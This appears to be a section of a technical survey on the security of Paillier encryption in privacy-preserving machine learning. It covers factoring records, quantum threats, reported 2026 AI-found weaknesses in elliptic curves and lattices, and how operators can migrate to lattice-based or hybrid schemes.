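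Sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with Anthropic's Claude and published both primes on a page titled *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026). Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors (GPUs). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which implies about 1,100 GPUs running at once. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, describes Weis as an Anthropic researcher and says he used idle GPUs.

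Software for numbers of this size uses the number field sieve, an elaborate version of a simple idea. To factor 679, look for squares that leave remainders with only small prime factors:

- 27² = 729 leaves 50 = 2 × 5².
- 29² = 841 leaves 162 = 2 × 9².

Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 8,100 = 90². So (27 × 29)² and 90² leave the same remainder when divided by 679. 27 × 29 is 783, which leaves a remainder of 104, so the difference 104 − 90 = 14 should share a factor with 679. That factor is 7, and 679 = 7 × 97.

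For a 270-digit number, the software has to collect an enormous number of such remainders before it can combine some into a square. The search splits into many independent pieces, so it suits GPUs. The 2020 team reported about 2,700 processor-core-years for RSA-250, and by the usual formula for the sieve, RSA-896 would take about 18,000. By that estimate, one GPU did the work of roughly 600 of the cores used in 2020.

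This was an engineering advance. Faster hardware and better software reduce the time needed to break keys of every length by a similar factor, but only a better algorithm would change how quickly that time grows with key length.

### Short keys and long keys

The sieve's running time grows roughly as

exp(1.923 · (ln n)^(1/3) · (ln ln n)^(2/3)).

The table uses this formula to scale up Weis's run. The results are rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms and memory limits.

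| Length of n | Work compared with RSA-896 | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1/250,000 | about an hour on one GPU |
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 years |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 years |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | 1 trillion years |
| 3,072 bits | 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁸ years |

Nobody has publicly factored a 1,024-bit RSA number, but Weis's GPUs could probably do it in about ten months. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost around $16 million, which a government or a large company could afford.

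Many of the experiments in the previous sections used keys this short. Bost and colleagues used 1,024-bit keys to time their encrypted classifiers, as did Hardy and colleagues to time logistic regression across two companies. Qin and colleagues' defence against sabotage and the original SecureBoost tests used 512-bit keys. Short keys do no harm in an experiment on public data, but a company that copied these settings would put its customers' data at risk.

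A key becomes a more attractive target as more people use it. Nikolaenko and colleagues, who used a 1,024-bit modulus for their ridge regression, recommended long-lived keys. If 100 million people encrypted their data with one such 1,024-bit key, an attacker who spent $16 million to break it would get each person's records for 16 cents. Changing keys every month would force the attacker to pay to break a new key for each month's data.

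The same method cannot feasibly factor a 2,048-bit modulus, because ten million GPUs would need about 100,000 years. *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) gives a lower estimate of about ten billion times the work of factoring RSA-260, which is still around 100 billion GPU-years. A 2,048-bit key is therefore safe from more GPUs and better code, although a new algorithm could change this without warning.

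### Quantum computers

A large quantum computer would break Paillier keys of any practical length. In 1994, Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that factors the modulus n by finding how often the powers of a number repeat modulo n. With n = 35, the powers of 2 first return to 1 at 2^12. Halving the exponent gives 2^6 = 64, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 35. The numbers on either side of 29 each share a factor with 35, since 28 is a multiple of 7 and 30 is a multiple of 5. For a real modulus, an ordinary computer can do every step except finding how often the powers repeat, which would take far too long.

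Longer keys add little protection against Shor's algorithm, which would factor the modulus on a quantum computer. The number of operations it needs grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so a 3,072-bit modulus takes about 3.4 times as many as a 2,048-bit one. The same change multiplies the work for the number field sieve, the best known classical attack, by about four million.

In 2019, Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit modulus would take eight hours on a machine with 20 million noisy qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. In 2025, Gidney reduced the number of qubits to fewer than a million, with a runtime of less than a week. This twentyfold reduction came from better algorithms and error correction, without assuming better hardware. Today's machines are nowhere near that requirement, and Cook notes that they can't yet factor even 21 without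 cheating.

The US standards institute NIST has nevertheless set dates for retiring the schemes that Shor's algorithm would break. Its draft plan deprecated keys with 112-bit security (the level of a 2,048-bit modulus) after 2030, meaning people could still use them at their own risk. The final plan, set out in *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), is stricter. It deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030, according to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026). The last year NIST's standards will allow them is 2035, according to *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026).

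NIST never approved Paillier, so these dates do not bind its users directly. But Paillier and RSA use the same kind of modulus, so a machine that can factor one can also factor the other.

Whether Paillier is safe enough for stored data depends on how long the data must stay secret. On SMBlog, Bellovin contrasts the NSA, which wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, with a shopper who doesn't care whether anyone can read an old purchase history by then. In machine learning, a missed loan payment may matter little after 20 years, but a child's diagnosis can stay sensitive for a lifetime, and a genetic marker also reveals something about the child's relatives. Anyone who sends data like the diagnosis or the marker under Paillier encryption in 2026 is betting that nobody will both keep the ciphertext and build a large quantum computer while the data is still sensitive.

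### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In the announcement, reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" and warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

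Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Neither the NSA nor the companies named an algorithm, so nobody can tell from their statements whether Paillier is safe or broken. Outsiders have looked for clues in the NSA's technical advice. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) points out that the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes widely used 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, and that the NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda infers that the curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Bellovin takes the continued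 acceptance of RSA as a sign that AI systems have made no progress on factoring.

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already called for RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same advice would have appeared with or without a new attack. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and at first told people to assume RSA was affected too. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, reports that Prince then softened this to "follow the NSA guidelines".

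Later reports also point to elliptic curves. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had described P-256, a common 256-bit curve, as broken. On 8 December, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Identified, OpenAI Reproduced Elliptic-Curve Weakness* (2026) put Anthropic's discovery in October and OpenAI's in November. More details may be slow to appear because, according to a Reuters report cited by Soghoian, the NSA has halted the companies' cryptography research and wants to see any future findings first.

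If these reports are right, they are mildly reassuring about factoring. They provide no evidence about the problem Paillier's security relies on, which is recognising n-th powers modulo n², because an attack that solves it could leave RSA secure.

A weakness in elliptic curves could also expose data in Paillier systems, even if Paillier itself remained secure. Valsorda notes that most connections without post-quantum protection use 256-bit curves. Nikolaenko and colleagues' ridge regression system and Phong and colleagues' shared-key system both rely on secure connections to keep ciphertexts from a party that holds the decryption key. If that party recorded the traffic and later broke the connection's encryption, it could decrypt every contribution. Operators should therefore move their connections to post-quantum encryption even before they replace Paillier.

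### How safe the lattice-based alternatives are

The security of CKKS and BFV, the main lattice-based schemes for encrypted machine learning, rests on a problem called learning with errors rather than on factoring. Suppose the secret is the pair (2, 3). Somebody publishes the coefficients 4 and 7 with the result 30, which is the true value, 4 × 2 + 7 × 3 = 29, plus a small error. Two such equations would be enough to find the secret if they had no errors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it when there are errors and hundreds of unknowns.

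CKKS and BFV save time and space by replacing the individual numbers with polynomials, which gives the problem extra algebraic structure. Cryptographers call the resulting lattices structured. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack that exploits this structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, growing roughly like n^(log n), where n now stands for the length of the polynomials. This is much slower than the exponential growth of earlier attacks.

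The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of experts who had seen the work in advance, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation against NIST's lattice-based standards than the best earlier attacks. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest keys this way, whereas Shor's algorithm needs only billions of operations to factor a 2,048-bit modulus. Quantum computers are therefore still a much greater threat to Paillier than to these standards.

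Larger keys would add less protection against this attack than against an exponential one. If the attack's cost were exactly n^(log₂ n), lengthening the polynomials from 256 to 16,384 coefficients would raise it from 2^64 to 2^196, roughly tripling the exponent. With an exponential attack, the exponent would grow 64-fold. The real costs are far higher, so these figures illustrate only the growth. CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but does not know whether they will make it practical.

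Such improvements may threaten CKKS and BFV more than they threaten NIST's standards. The standards keep their polynomials at 256 coefficients and reach higher security levels by using more polynomials. CKKS and BFV use much longer polynomials, such as those with 16,384 coefficients in Ben Ali and colleagues' tests, and the new attack's advantage over older ones grows most as polynomials get longer. CIRG estimated the attack's resource requirements only for the standards, and NIST (2026) likewise expressed confidence only in its own standards, which include no homomorphic scheme.

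CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic problems always take exponential time. The attacks take slightly less than exponential time, but CIRG doesn't estimate how much computation they would need in practice. A subexponential attack doesn't necessarily make a scheme unusable. The number field sieve is subexponential, and users of RSA and Paillier have countered it for decades by choosing longer keys.

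Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or classical, and some of its other results support their security. These lattices are less efficient, but systems that only add encrypted numbers can use them, as Phong and colleagues' lattice version did.

### Changing schemes

CIRG recommends designing systems so that operators can replace one scheme with another quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports similar advice from the NSA. How hard it is to replace Paillier depends on what else the protocol uses. If a server only adds ciphertexts, developers can put encryption, addition and decryption behind a common interface and label each ciphertext with its scheme and key. Replacing Paillier then means issuing new keys and encrypting the next round of data with them.

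Other protocols, such as those that use blinding, depend on Paillier's exact arithmetic modulo n. Because BFV is also exact, it can replace Paillier in these protocols more easily than CKKS can. Either scheme needs new versions of threshold decryption and zero-knowledge proofs.

Sharing decrypted results can also expose the private key in CKKS, but not in Paillier. In 2021, Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that the small errors in CKKS results can reveal the key to someone who also has the ciphertexts. The key holder therefore has to add more noise before publishing any results.

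CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. For encrypted sums, each participant can split its value into two random shares, encrypt one with Paillier and the other with a lattice-based scheme, and let the server add the two kinds separately. Working modulo 100, one participant might split 4 into 70 and 34, and another might split 9 into 55 and 54. The Paillier shares add up to 125 and the lattice shares to 88. Their total is 213, or 13 modulo 100, which is the sum of 4 and 9. Somebody who breaks only one scheme sees random numbers. Each participant has to encrypt twice, but packing may make the extra work acceptable for data that must stay secret for decades.

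Operators who keep Paillier for now can at least use 3,072-bit keys, although these make encryption slower. They can also reduce what a future break would reveal. A hospital that adds up its patients' records before encrypting them exposes only its totals, and a server that deletes old ciphertexts leaves less to steal. Switching schemes does not protect ciphertexts that somebody has already copied, so operators should first move the data that must stay secret longest.
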